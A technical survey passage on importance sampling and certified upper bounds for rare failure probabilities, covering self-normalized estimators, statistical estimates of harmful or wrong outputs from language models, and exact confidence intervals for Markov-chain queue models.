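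- *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) also covers both directions. It bounds the absolute error of an estimator with smoothed weights, without assuming that the original weights are bounded. Its purpose is to learn a good policy from a large collection, and it treats the bias due to smoothing as a separate term.
- *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) needs even less than a finite variance. If the mean of the weighted reward raised to the power 1 + ε is finite, with ε between 0 and 1, its error shrinks as n^(−ε/(1+ε)). This guarantee concerns regret, which is how much worse the chosen policy is than the best available one, so it does not give an upper bound on failure.

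### Self-normalized weights

A self-normalized estimator divides the sum of the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

p̂ = (w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Analysts often need the self-normalized estimator when they know P only up to a constant. For example, a formula might show that one condition is three times as likely as another without giving the probability of either. Every weight then contains the same unknown factor, which cancels in the ratio. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) notes that this is the only usable importance-sampling estimator in many applications, and that it can be more efficient even when the constant is known. The self-normalized estimate always lies between 0 and 1, unlike the ordinary estimate.

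The estimator is biased. With one run, the weight cancels and p̂ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes, so its expected value is the failure probability under Q, which is 0.5 in the Gaussian example. The bias disappears as n grows. Metelli and colleagues proved that the bias is at most √((d₂ − 1)/n) for outcomes between 0 and 1, but this bound is above 9 for the Gaussian example with 100,000 runs, so it gives no information.

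They also derived a lower bound for the self-normalized estimator using Cantelli's inequality. Its margin is

2·√(d₂·(4 − 3δ)/(δ·n)),

about four times the margin for ordinary weights at 95% confidence. An analyst would need 16 times as many records for the same margin. Self-normalization often reduces the actual error, but here it makes the guarantee weaker.

Self-normalization also removes the safeguard that mirroring provides. When the runs miss a region, its probability is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. In the Gaussian example, p̂ is typically about 4.5×10⁻⁵ (3.17×10⁻⁵ divided by 0.7), which is slightly higher than the ordinary estimate but still about six times too low. If Q leaves out a region completely, p̂ converges to the failure probability among the conditions that Q covers.

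If no run fails, the self-normalized failure estimate p̂ is zero, whatever the weights are. Estimating success instead doesn't help, because the self-normalized estimate of success is always 1 − p̂. Suppose a system passes all 100,000 runs and their average weight is 0.7. The self-normalized estimate of success is 1, while the ordinary estimate is 0.7, which reflects that the missing 30% could contain failures.

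### A finite-sample bound for self-normalized weights

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, proved a much sharper lower bound without truncation. They studied contextual bandits, in which a policy sees a situation, called the context, takes one action and receives a reward. With probability at least 1 − δ,

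true value ≥ b·(estimate − ε) − √(L/(2n)), where L = ln(2/δ).

Each part of the formula allows for a different source of error:

- The margin ε allows for chance in the logged actions. It comes from the Efron–Stein method, which measures how much the estimate could change if a fresh draw replaced one record. The possible change is small when no record has a large share of the total weight.
- The factor b, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias. It is close to 1 when the old and new policies are similar.
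- The last term allows for chance in the contexts, using Hoeffding's inequality.

The exact margin is

ε = √( 2·(V + U)·(L + ½·ln(1 + V/U)) ).

Here V is the sum of the squared effects of replacing each record, and U is the average of V over new draws of the actions. V, U and b can be calculated by holding the logged contexts fixed and repeatedly drawing new actions from the old policy. Kuzborskij and colleagues therefore call the bound semi-empirical. It requires knowing the old policy exactly, but not how contexts or rewards arise.

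The bound also requires exactly one action in each context to have reward 1 and all others to have reward 0, as in a classification task with one correct label. The original paper did not have this restriction, and a later correction added it because of a problem in the proof. The proof used Harris's inequality, which applies when one function of independent quantities rises while another falls. The inequality may not apply here because the rewards and the weights both depend on the logged actions. Whether the original claim is true remains open. The correction usually made little difference in the paper's experiments. With 5,000 artificial records, for example, b fell from about 0.99 to 0.96 for one policy. The drop was larger for another policy on a dataset of 1,484 records, where b fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

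In one experiment, they computed bounds from 10,000 artificial records that were as informative as about 655 equally weighted ones. Their lower bound never exceeded the true value in 100 repetitions. At confidence levels of 90% or more, it was considerably tighter than the alternatives with finite-sample guarantees. A method called empirical likelihood came closer to the true value on average, but its guarantee holds only as the number of records goes to infinity, and at high confidence levels its bound was wrong more often than the stated confidence level allows.

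They also used the bounds to choose among three policies. With 5,000 artificial records, choosing the policy with the highest self-normalized lower bound gave an average reward of 1.000, compared with 0.710 for a bound based on smoothed weights and 0.844 for empirical likelihood. On eight real datasets, the self-normalized bound averaged 0.90 or 0.91, though the smoothed-weight bounds did about as well on the largest ones. Ryu and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee of how fast the self-normalized bound approaches the true value.

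Kuzborskij and colleagues say that their inequality is symmetrical and should in principle also give an upper bound, but for rare failures the margin would be far too large. Suppose the old and new policies are identical, so every weight is 1, and a million records contain no failures. Then V and U are both 4/n, and ε is 0.008 at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound from the same records is 3×10⁻⁶.

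The bias correction would also need a different proof. If the one rewarded action has a very large weight, that weight enters both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, which makes the expected estimate too low. This error is harmless for a lower bound on the value. For an upper bound on failure, where the "reward" is a failure, the analyst would have to limit the weight of a failing action, even though self-normalization seemed to make such a limit unnecessary.

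In recent work, Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues extend their two-stage analysis of self-normalized estimators to a version whose denominator cannot fall below a fixed multiple of n, which prevents a small total weight from inflating the estimate.

*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds on the error in both directions, for ordinary and self-normalized weights. It quotes an earlier result that an error of at most η, with probability 1 − δ, takes about

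4·(d₂ − 1)/(δ·η²)

records for outcomes between 0 and 1. For the Gaussian example with η = 10⁻⁵, this is 7×10¹⁸ at 95% confidence. The new bounds use other measures of the distance between P and Q, so they can apply even when d₂ is infinite. To turn them into a certified upper bound, the analyst still needs a known limit on that distance, which is hard to establish when P is known only up to a constant.

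*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a finite-sample result without that limit, but only for the average of a self-normalized estimate of the divergence between P and Q. That average depends only on the weights, not on which runs fail, so the result cannot bound p.

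## Language models: rare-failure estimates without certified upper bounds

Testers of language models can choose their own proposal, unlike analysts who work from a fixed log. They can often calculate the weights exactly too. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply the ones for the tokens in a response to get the probability of the whole response. In 2026, several groups used their choice of proposal to estimate failure probabilities so small that ordinary testing would need a very large number of samples, but their importance-sampling estimates do not come with certified upper bounds.

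### A proposal learned from wrong answers

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on nine families of school arithmetic problems. Each family is a template with blanks for names and numbers, and under P every way of filling the blanks is equally likely. The model answers each problem K times and fails if its most common answer is wrong. Taking the most common answer filters out most random slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes repeatedly.

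These mistakes cluster around particular numbers. In one family, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a separate distribution for each blank. In each of ten rounds, each distribution moved a tenth of the way towards the values in the weighted failures. The final proposal took 10%, 30% or 50% of its draws from P, which capped the weights at 10, 3.3 or 2 respectively.

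Importance sampling reduced the number of runs most for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with 16 answers per problem, where it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary testing for an interval of the same width. The paper's measures of how unevenly the failures were spread imply that at least 99.8% of the failures in this family shared the same two numbers. Its example of a failure is 35 × 43. Ordinary testing produces this product once in 540 problems, and the model gets it wrong about half the time. If every round of learning finds failures, the final proposal produces it in about 40% of runs.

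With only four answers per problem, the saving in the same family was a factor of 1.06. No other combination of model and family saved more than a factor of about 17, and a few saved nothing.

### What the 99% intervals guarantee

The intervals use the normal approximation, so they have no finite-sample guarantee. To check them, Kim and colleagues drew 100 sets of runs for each setting and counted how many of the intervals contained a reference value estimated from a billion ordinary draws. They calculated savings only for settings where that share was within one percentage point of 99%.

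This check would expose a missed region of any importance, because a billion draws at a failure probability of 2.5×10⁻⁴ contain about 250,000 failures, which makes the reference accurate to about 0.2%. But a hundred sets are too few to measure coverage precisely. A setting with a true coverage of 97%, three times the permitted error rate, would pass with a probability of 42%. The reported reductions in computation come from the passing settings that needed the least, and this selection favours settings that passed by luck. A tester with a new model would have no reference and so could not filter settings this way.

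The billion draws were feasible because none required running the model again. Kim and colleagues generated 16 to 40 answers to every problem in advance, and each "run" picks K of a problem's stored answers at random, with replacement, and takes the vote. The intervals and the reference therefore both describe the stored answers. If all the stored answers to a problem are correct, its simulated failure probability is zero, even if the live model sometimes gets it wrong.

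The difference matters most when no run fails. In that case Kim and colleagues report the Clopper–Pearson bound for a million runs, 5.3×10⁻⁶. This bound is valid in principle, because the proposal stays at P until a failure occurs, so every weight remains 1. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B had only 16 stored answers per problem, enough for one independent vote of 16. One family in which it showed no failures has 108,000 problems, and that many independent votes give a looser bound of 4.9×10⁻⁵ at the same confidence level.

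### The price of a certificate

Suppose the million runs were fresh, with the final proposal fixed beforehand. For gpt-oss-20b in a family of problems about fish, the estimate was 2.54×10⁻⁴ with a margin of 1.9×10⁻⁵. When 10% of the draws come from P, the weight limit B is 10, and the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound at 99% confidence is

7 × 10 × ln(200) / (3 × 10⁶) = 1.2×10⁻⁴.

This term alone is about half the estimate and more than six times the reported margin. It depends only on B, n and δ, so a better proposal would not reduce it. The table compares several upper limits for a million runs, using the standard errors that Kim and colleagues report.

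| Method | Draws from P | 99% upper limit | Certified for fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 10% | 2.7×10⁻⁴ | No |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10% | 4.0×10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Betting, half the maximum stake | 10% | 3.5×10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 50% | 3.0×10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Betting, half the maximum stake | 50% | 2.8×10⁻⁴ | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson, ordinary runs | 100% | 2.9×10⁻⁴ | Yes |

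Importance sampling reduced the number of runs needed for this estimate by a factor of about four, but most of the certified bounds are higher than the one from ordinary runs. Taking more draws from P helps because it lowers the weight limit while barely increasing the standard error. The lowest bound in the table is only a few per cent below the one from ordinary runs.

### What a small family of problems allows

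The nine families have between 80,000 and about 231,000 members, so a million runs would cover most of them about ten times. If the model always gave the same answer to the same problem, one pass through a family would give p exactly, with no need for a confidence level. In a family of 90,000, a single failing problem would make p 1.1×10⁻⁵, so such a model could reach 99.999% accuracy there only by solving every problem.

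The models in the study sample their answers at random, so each problem has its own failure probability r, and p is the average of these. Running every problem equally often removes the randomness in choosing problems but not in the model's answers. The zero-failure bound still holds, because the probability of seeing no failures is the product of (1 − r) over all n runs. For a given p, this product is largest when every r is the same, so it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, as in ordinary testing.

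The stored answers also allow an exact calculation of the reference value, which a billion draws only approximated. For each problem, the number of stored answers of each kind determines the probability that a vote of K redrawn answers is wrong. The reference value is the average of these probabilities over the family.

A tester who wants a certificate for the live model can also divide the family into groups whose sizes are known. Suppose that an earlier batch of runs points to a group G. The tester then takes fresh runs inside G and outside it, and calculates a separate Clopper–Pearson bound for each part, allowing an error probability of δ/2 for each:

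p ≤ P(G)·U_G + (1 − P(G))·U_rest.

For Gemini's errors on 35 × 43, P(G) is 1/540. With 100,000 runs inside G and 900,000 outside, and no failures outside, the certified bound is about 1.3×10⁻⁵ above the estimate of 9.5×10⁻⁴. Kim and colleagues' uncertified margin is 1.4×10⁻⁵, and a million ordinary runs would give a certified margin of about 7.4×10⁻⁵. Splitting works well here because each part has counts of successes and failures, so no term depends on a maximum weight. It would help much less if the failures were scattered over many combinations of numbers.

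### Mixing at every token or once per response

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept each request fixed and sampled the responses. P is now the target model's distribution of responses to a single request, and p is the probability that a second model, acting as a judge, labels a response harmful. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

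Angell and colleagues sampled from a proposal model, an altered version of the target model that produces harmful responses more often. They used the cross-entropy method to select a proposal close to the distribution of the target's own harmful responses. Estimates from 1,000 weighted responses generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones.

These are unbiased point estimates without upper bounds. The comparison also leaves out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses were harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that was 82% of the requests. The true probability for any one of them could be as high as 3×10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, so ordinary testing cannot confirm the very low estimates. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was 5×10⁻¹². A harmless-looking change of wording raised it to 1.5×10⁻³, so even a correct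 bound for one wording may not hold for another.

Angell and colleagues also mix the altered model with the target, but they do so at every token. Let α be the target model's share of the mixture (for the cruise-control system, α was the surrogate's share). If the target gives the next token probability a and the altered model gives it probability b, the proposal gives it

(1 − α)·b + α·a ≥ α·a.

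The ratio for one token is therefore at most 1/α. The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its T tokens, so it is at most (1/α)ᵀ. The weight equals this bound when the altered model gives every token in the response a probability of zero.

A tester can instead choose one of the two models at random and use it to generate the whole response. This is an ordinary defensive mixture, so the weight is at most 1/α, however long the response is.

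| Target model's share α | Every token, 20 tokens | Every token, 100 tokens | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.0×10⁶ | 1.3×10³⁰ | 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 3.8×10⁴ | 1.1 |

Suppose that α = 0.5 and that the target model can give a harmful 100-token response in which the altered model avoids every token. Mixing the models at every token makes this response about 10³⁰ times rarer than in normal use, so no realistic test would include it. Mixing whole responses makes it at most twice as rare and takes no extra computation, since the tester has to calculate the response's probability under both models either way.

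Angell and colleagues sometimes switch back to the target model after a certain number of tokens. The probabilities of the remaining tokens are then the same in the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and T counts only the tokens before the switch. With α = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, the limit is 32.

Even with the lower limit, a small sample is not enough for a certificate. Angell and colleagues report that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. If half of those responses came from the target model through whole-response mixing, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound at 95% confidence would be 0.034. Sampling 500 ordinary responses and finding none harmful gives a bound of 0.006, which is about 60 times the probability being estimated.

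### Estimates of exactly zero

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the samples contain no failures, which makes both the estimate and its normal-approximation interval exactly zero. A small story-writing model continued one opening, and a toxic story counted as a failure. The probability of failure, estimated from a million ordinary samples, was about 1.24×10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the method of Angell and colleagues returned zero 10.9% of the time, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer each partial response towards a failure, did so 12.5% of the time. Both methods improve greatly on ordinary sampling, which would return zero about 84% of the time with the same budget. But an upper limit of zero is below the true probability, so the limits were too low in more than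 10% of tests, whereas 95% confidence allows at most 5% and 99% confidence at most 1%.

Liu and colleagues developed a method that draws every token from the original model. It generates many responses in parallel and stops at fixed points to sort the unfinished ones into groups that seem similarly likely to end in failure. It copies responses in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, then adjusts the weights to keep each group's total weight the same. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, though the choice affects its variance. The best version returned an estimate of zero 2.9% of the time. A version with random groups did so 91.2% of the time, more often than ordinary sampling.

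Their confidence theory holds only as the number of samples grows without limit. Because the method copies responses, the samples within one estimate are not independent, so bounds for independent runs do not apply to them. A tester could repeat the whole procedure 40 times and compute a bound from the estimates, which each lie between 0 and 1, but even if all 40 were zero, the upper bound at 95% confidence would be 0.07. The same number of ordinary samples, about 573,000, would typically contain seven failures and give a certified bound of 2.3×10⁻⁵.

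A nonzero estimate can also be too low. Liu and colleagues prepared each method for one definition of toxicity, then reused its samples with a broader one, which raised the reference probability from 4.4×10⁻⁵ to 2.9×10⁻⁴. The method of Angell and colleagues was accurate to about 3% on the original definition but 58% too low on the broader one, because its proposal rarely produced the newly included responses. The new method's estimates were within 2% when it grouped responses by the model's internal state early on, because it had kept sampling from the original model.

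Estimates of zero are also common when testers search for unusual inputs instead of unusual responses. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two importance-sampling methods that search over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Earlier comparisons of these methods hid this problem because researchers used the true probabilities to adjust all the estimates before measuring error. They did this because their error measure was infinite for an estimate of zero, but a tester of a new model does not have the true probabilities.

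Another method in the same comparison recombines pieces of the model's internal activity to create artificial cases. It avoids estimates of zero and tends to overestimate, which improves its score when the error measure penalizes underestimates more heavily. But its estimates are not upper bounds, because nothing limits how often or how far an individual estimate falls below the true value. Parulekar and Liu say that their method, which also works on internal activity, estimates risk and does not certify safety.

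### Lower bounds from harmful responses found

A tester who finds a harmful response can calculate its exact probability from the model. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) used this to prove a lower bound on p in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treat all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds one token. A search follows branches that seem likely to become harmful, checks each partial response, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Different responses cannot occur in the same run, so the sum can never exceed p. The bound holds with certainty, not just at some confidence level, and a poor search only makes it smaller.

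Once a partial response is harmful, Nazeri and colleagues count every continuation of it as harmful too, so they can add the probability of the whole branch without exploring it further. The sum is valid only if every continuation does meet the definition of harm. A judge model might flag the beginning of a response but accept the complete text, for example if the text goes on to reject what it has just quoted. The search must also remove each branch after counting it, or the same probability could enter the sum twice. The published pseudocode for the second phase does not show this step.

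In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the search generated 1,000 tokens and gave a proven lower bound on p of 4.25×10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced about 70 complete responses, none of them harmful, which gave an upper bound of 0.052, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. Both bounds apply only to the chosen sampling settings. At a lower temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely, the proven lower bound fell to 3.76×10⁻¹⁹.

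Finding more failures can only raise the lower bound. To lower the upper bound, a tester has to show that other responses are safe. If H is the total probability of the responses found to be harmful and S the total probability of those found to be safe, then

H ≤ p ≤ 1 − S.

Neither side can be improved without further information, because the remaining responses could all be safe or all be harmful. Safe responses are harder to count than harmful ones. Once a response begins harmfully, every continuation counts as harmful, but a response that begins safely can still become harmful, so the tester has to follow it to the end. Even if each token has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token response has a total probability of only 2.7×10⁻⁵. Proving in this way that p is below 10⁻⁶ would require complete safe responses with a total probability of at least 99.9999%.

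Safe responses are more useful when the model often gives the same ones. Suppose that a few standard refusals make up 99% of its responses to a request and the judge has confirmed that they are safe. The tester can subtract their probabilities from the tree and sample only from the remaining 1%. If a thousand samples from that 1% included no harmful response, the upper bound would be 3×10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, a hundred times lower than if the thousand had been sampled from all responses.

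## Tandem queues: a weight bound proved by comparing two Markov chains

A tester who knows every transition probability of a system can sometimes prove a weight bound far below 1. Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012) did this in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking* by comparing the system with a smaller one. They present this as the first importance sampling method with a true confidence interval, meaning one that holds for a finite number of runs without relying on the normal approximation.

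The method applies to Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random from state to state, and the probabilities of the next move depend only on the current state. The main example is a pair of queues in tandem, a standard test for importance sampling. Customers join the first queue, move to the second when the first server finishes with them, and leave when the second server finishes. Each step brings one of three events:

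- a customer arrives, with probability λ
- the first server finishes, with probability ρ₁
- the second server finishes, with probability ρ₂

The three probabilities add up to 1, and nothing happens if the selected server has no customer. A run starts with one customer in the first queue and fails if the total number of customers reaches N before the system empties. With λ = 0.1, ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0.45 and N = 50, the failure probability p is 3.8×10⁻³¹.

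A computer can find p for two short queues by solving one linear equation per state. But with N = 50, the number of states grows from 1,326 for two queues to 418 billion for eleven.

### A smaller chain that overflows at least as often

The smaller chain has the same two queues, but the second can hold at most R customers. When it is full, customers stay in the first queue. The smaller chain therefore merges all states of the larger one that have the same total number of customers and at least R in the second queue. With N = 50 and R = 3, this reduces the number of states from 1,326 to 198.

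Blocking customers keeps them in the system longer, so the small chain should overflow at least as often. Barbot and colleagues proved such comparisons by coupling, which means running two chains on the same random events so that one always stays ahead of the other. Barbot's doctoral thesis, *Accélération pour le Model Checking Statistique* (2014), sets out the argument event by event.

Suppose that both chains start from the same state and that a single random draw decides the event for both. After every step, the small chain has at least as many customers in total as the large one, and at least as many in its first queue:

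- An arrival adds one customer to both first queues.
- When the first server finishes, neither total changes. The small chain's first queue could fall behind only if the two first queues were equally long, but then a customer who moves on in the small chain has a counterpart who moves on in the large one.
- When the second server finishes, the small chain's total could fall behind only if the totals were equal. The large chain then has at least as many customers in its second queue, so if someone leaves the small chain, someone also leaves the large one.

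The small chain therefore reaches N no later than the large one, and its overflow probability is at least p.

Using the small chain to steer the simulation takes a slightly stronger condition. Let v(s) be the probability that the small chain overflows when it starts from the state that matches s. Barbot and colleagues require that, for every state s with v(s) > 0,

sum over next states s′ of P(s, s′)·v(s′) ≤ v(s).

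Here P(s, s′) is the large chain's probability of moving from s to s′. The condition means that one step of the large chain must not raise v on average. They call a small chain that meets this condition a reduction with guaranteed variance.

If the large chain moved exactly as the small one does, the two sides would be equal. For the queues, the moves lead to different states of the small chain only when the second server finishes and the second queue has more than R customers. With n₁ and n₂ customers in the two queues, the large chain's new state then matches (n₁ + n₂ − R − 1, R), while the small chain moves to (n₁ + n₂ − R, R − 1). Both states have the same total number of customers, but the small chain's state has one more in the first queue. By the coupling argument, that state is at least as likely to lead to overflow, so the condition holds.

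### Giving every failure the same weight

The tester now solves the small chain numerically and uses v to change the large chain's transition probabilities to

P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′)·v(s′)/v(s).

Moves that bring an overflow closer become more likely. The guaranteed-variance condition ensures that the new probabilities add up to at most 1. If they add up to less than 1, the run stops with the remaining probability, and a stopped run counts as a pass.

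A run that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T has a weight equal to the product of P/P′ over its steps. If it ends in an overflow, the weight is

v(s₀)/v(s₁) × v(s₁)/v(s₂) × … × v(s_T−1)/v(s_T) = v(s₀)/v(s_T) = v(s₀).

The intermediate terms all cancel, and v(s_T) is 1 because the overflow has happened. Every run that fails therefore has the same weight, B = v(s₀), regardless of its path or length.

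Each run now gives either B or zero, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with probability p/B. The tester can compute the Clopper–Pearson interval for p/B and multiply both ends by B. The resulting interval for p is exact because every failure has weight B. In the cruise-control example, multiplying by the weight limit gave a useless bound because most failures had much smaller weights.

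The variance of one weighted result is

B·p − p².

The variance of ordinary testing is p − p², so the method reduces the variance by a factor of about 1/B when p is much smaller than B. If the small chain guided the sampling perfectly, B would equal p and the steered chain would be the zero-variance proposal that Owen describes.

Suppose the small chain overflows with probability 10⁻¹². The coupling then implies, before any simulation, that p is at most 10⁻¹². If 200 of 1,000 steered runs overflow, the estimate is 2×10⁻¹³ and the 95% confidence upper bound is 2.2×10⁻¹³. Ordinary testing would need about 10¹⁵ runs for an equally tight bound. If none of the 1,000 runs overflowed, the formula B(1 − δ^(1/n)) would give an upper bound of 3×10⁻¹⁵.

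### Results on queues and random walks

For two queues with N = 50, Barbot and colleagues used R = 4 and 20,000 runs. Their interval was 9.6×10⁻³³ wide, about a fortieth of p. An efficient method that Dupuis and colleagues published in 2007 gave an interval that was more than six times wider and relied on the normal approximation.

They then made arrivals almost as frequent as departures and raised N to 5,000. The numerical solver had not finished after 12 hours. The new method took 69 minutes, most of it spent solving the small chain, and estimated p at 7.1×10⁻¹³⁰.

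The table gives results for other systems. The times include solving the small chain.

| System | States | Runs | Estimate of p | Interval width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven queues, total reaches 50 | 4.2×10¹¹ | 100,000 | 5.2×10⁻⁴¹ | 2.5×10⁻⁴³ | 3.3 days |
| Eleven random walkers | 8.0×10¹² | 321,000 | 7.9×10⁻¹⁸ | 7.9×10⁻¹⁹ | 19 hours |
| Second queue reaches 50 | infinite | 5,000 | 3.8×10⁻¹¹ | 7.2×10⁻¹² | 13 seconds |
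| Second queue reaches 1,000 | infinite | 3,000 | 4.0×10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 4.0×10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 7 hours |

The result for eleven queues comes from Barbot's thesis. The small chain overflowed with probability 5.7×10⁻⁴¹, so about 92% of the steered runs failed. For eight queues, where an exact solution was still possible, the numerical solver needed 21 hours and 37 gigabytes of memory. The new method took 28 minutes, and its interval contained the exact value.

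Barbot also tested a simpler scheme, which swaps the arrival rate with the slowest service rate. For nine queues and a limit of 30 customers, p is 2.2×10⁻²³, but this scheme's estimate was 3.8×10⁻³⁰, too low by a factor of nearly six million.

The walkers represent processes that can each finish or abort. Each walker starts in the middle of a row of 15 positions and tends to move towards the finishing end. The system fails if a majority reach the other end. Walkers at the same position interfere with each other. The small chain ignores this interaction, so it only needs to record how many walkers are at each position, which takes about 4.5 million states.

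In this experiment, Barbot and colleagues stopped sampling when the interval's width fell to a tenth of the estimate. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee does not cover that stopping rule, though the effect is probably small with hundreds of thousands of runs.

In the last two rows of the table, a run fails if the second queue reaches a limit before it empties. The first queue can grow without bound, so the large chain has infinitely many states. The small chain behaves as if the first queue could never run out once it has R customers. At a limit of 1,000, this made the small chain's overflow probability about 80 times p. Only about 37 of the 3,000 runs failed, and the interval was as wide as the estimate.

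Equal weights do not always give the narrowest interval. Barbot also tried rescaling the new transition probabilities to add up to 1 instead of stopping some runs early. Failures then have different weights, none above B. For eleven queues, Hoeffding's inequality gave an interval about twice as wide as the one from equal weights. But the weighted results varied so little that the empirical Bernstein inequality would give one about a third as wide.

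### What the proof costs

The tester has to know every transition probability, design the small chain and prove that it meets the condition. In the 2012 experiments, the researchers designed the chain and proved the condition by hand. Barbot's thesis describes this work as difficult and tedious.

The small chain must be small enough to solve, but its failure probability should be no more than about a thousand times p. Otherwise failures remain rare even in steered runs. Barbot gives a simple example in which these aims conflict. From its starting state, a system moves to a dangerous state with a tiny probability ε and otherwise to a fairly safe one. It then fails with probability 1 − ε from the dangerous state and ε from the safe one, so p is about 2ε. If the small chain merges these two states, the condition requires the merged state's failure probability to be at least 1 − ε. The weight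 limit is then close to 1, and steered runs fail no more often than ordinary ones.

Barbot and colleagues ran into this problem when estimating the probability that the second queue fills up before the first. Their small chain met the condition, but unless it was nearly as big as the large one, it failed far more often. They left this example unsolved.

The simulation can still run when the condition fails, because the software can rescale any transition probabilities that add to more than 1. The estimate is still unbiased, but the weights of failures are then at least B and have no upper limit. Barbot tried this on the dining philosophers, a model of processes competing for shared resources. Each philosopher needs two forks to eat, and the system fails if everyone picks up the fork on their right and waits for the other. For 15 philosophers, p was 3.4×10⁻¹⁶ but the estimate was 5.9×10⁻¹⁹,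 about 580 times too low. With 10 philosophers, a single run with a weight near 10⁻⁶ contributed more to the estimate than 5,000 runs with weights near 2×10⁻¹² combined.

Normal-approximation intervals can also fail here. For a model of chemical signals inside a cell, again without the guaranteed-variance condition, a nominal 99% interval from a million runs had an upper end of 5.9×10⁻²⁶, below the numerical solver's value of 8.2×10⁻²⁶.

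### Time limits and uncertain probabilities

Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny, in *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, extended the method to events that occur at random times and to failures within a deadline. They first convert the chain into one whose steps occur at a constant average rate. The number of steps before the deadline then follows a Poisson distribution, so

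p = sum over n of (probability of n steps) × (probability of failure within n steps).

The function v now depends on the number of steps left as well as the state. The test considered the probability that queues with a total limit of 50 customers overflow within 100 time units. Fewer than 50 steps could not cause an overflow, and more than 206 steps were extremely unlikely. For each number of steps n from 50 to 206, the test used 1,000 runs to compute a confidence interval with an error probability of one in a million.

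The final interval is still exact because it includes the largest possible error from leaving out higher values of n. Its error probability is the sum of the error probabilities for the separate intervals, about 0.0012. For eight queues with 45 trillion states, the estimate was 1.05×10⁻⁹ and the interval was 2.8×10⁻¹¹ wide. The computation took about three days.

Uncertainty about the transition probabilities is harder to include. Researchers have applied importance sampling to interval Markov chains, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range, but the weights are then uncertain too. If each true probability were 1% higher than the one used, the correct weight of a 100-step run would be about 2.7 times the calculated one.

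By the same event-by-event coupling argument, faster arrivals and slower service never make an overflow in the queues less likely. The tester can therefore apply the method to the chain with the fastest arrivals and slowest service in the allowed ranges. An upper bound for that chain is also valid for every other chain in the ranges.

### Automating the search for a proposal

Barbot's thesis identifies a class of systems for which software can construct the small chain. These systems consist of many processes that follow the same pattern of states and sometimes wait for one another, such as databases that synchronize their copies. Because these small chains meet the guaranteed-variance condition, the interval remains exact.

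A simpler analysis can find dead ends, states from which failure is impossible. If the simulation never enters a dead end, every remaining transition becomes at least as likely as before, so no weight exceeds 1. The tester can then use the empirical Bernstein or betting bound with B = 1. Avoiding dead ends reduces the variance, but when no failures are observed, the upper bound is no lower than in ordinary testing.

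Reijsbergen, de Boer, Scheinhardt and Juneja developed *Path-ZVA*, an automated method for highly reliable systems. It estimates the probability that a chain reaches a rare goal state before it returns to a fixed starting point. A measure of distance to the goal determines which transitions the method favours. Reijsbergen, de Boer and Scheinhardt later extended it to semi-Markov chains, in which the waiting time between events can follow any distribution.

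In his doctoral thesis, Reijsbergen extended an importance-sampling technique with bounded relative error to a broader range of models. Bounded relative error means that the standard deviation of Z is at most C·p for some constant C, however small p becomes. If the tester knows a proven value of C, Cantelli's inequality gives the certified upper bound

p ≤ estimate / (1 − C·√((1 − δ)/(δ·n))),

provided that the denominator is positive. With C = 10 and 100,000 runs, this is 16% above the estimate at 95% confidence. But a proof that some C exists does not provide a bound unless it also gives the value.

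Importance splitting, another way to simulate rare events, divides the route to a failure into levels and estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next. Dengler (2025) notes that, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need much human intuition to set up for each new system. But Barbot points out that its confidence intervals usually rely on large-sample approximations that are hard to check.

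### An equivalent proof for a neural controller

The weights cancel in the same way even if v does not come from a smaller chain. Any nonnegative function works if it is at least 1 at every failure and its expected value never increases in one step of the system. Control engineers call such a function a stochastic barrier certificate. For a neural controller with continuous states, the tester would have to find v and prove that it meets these conditions at infinitely many states.

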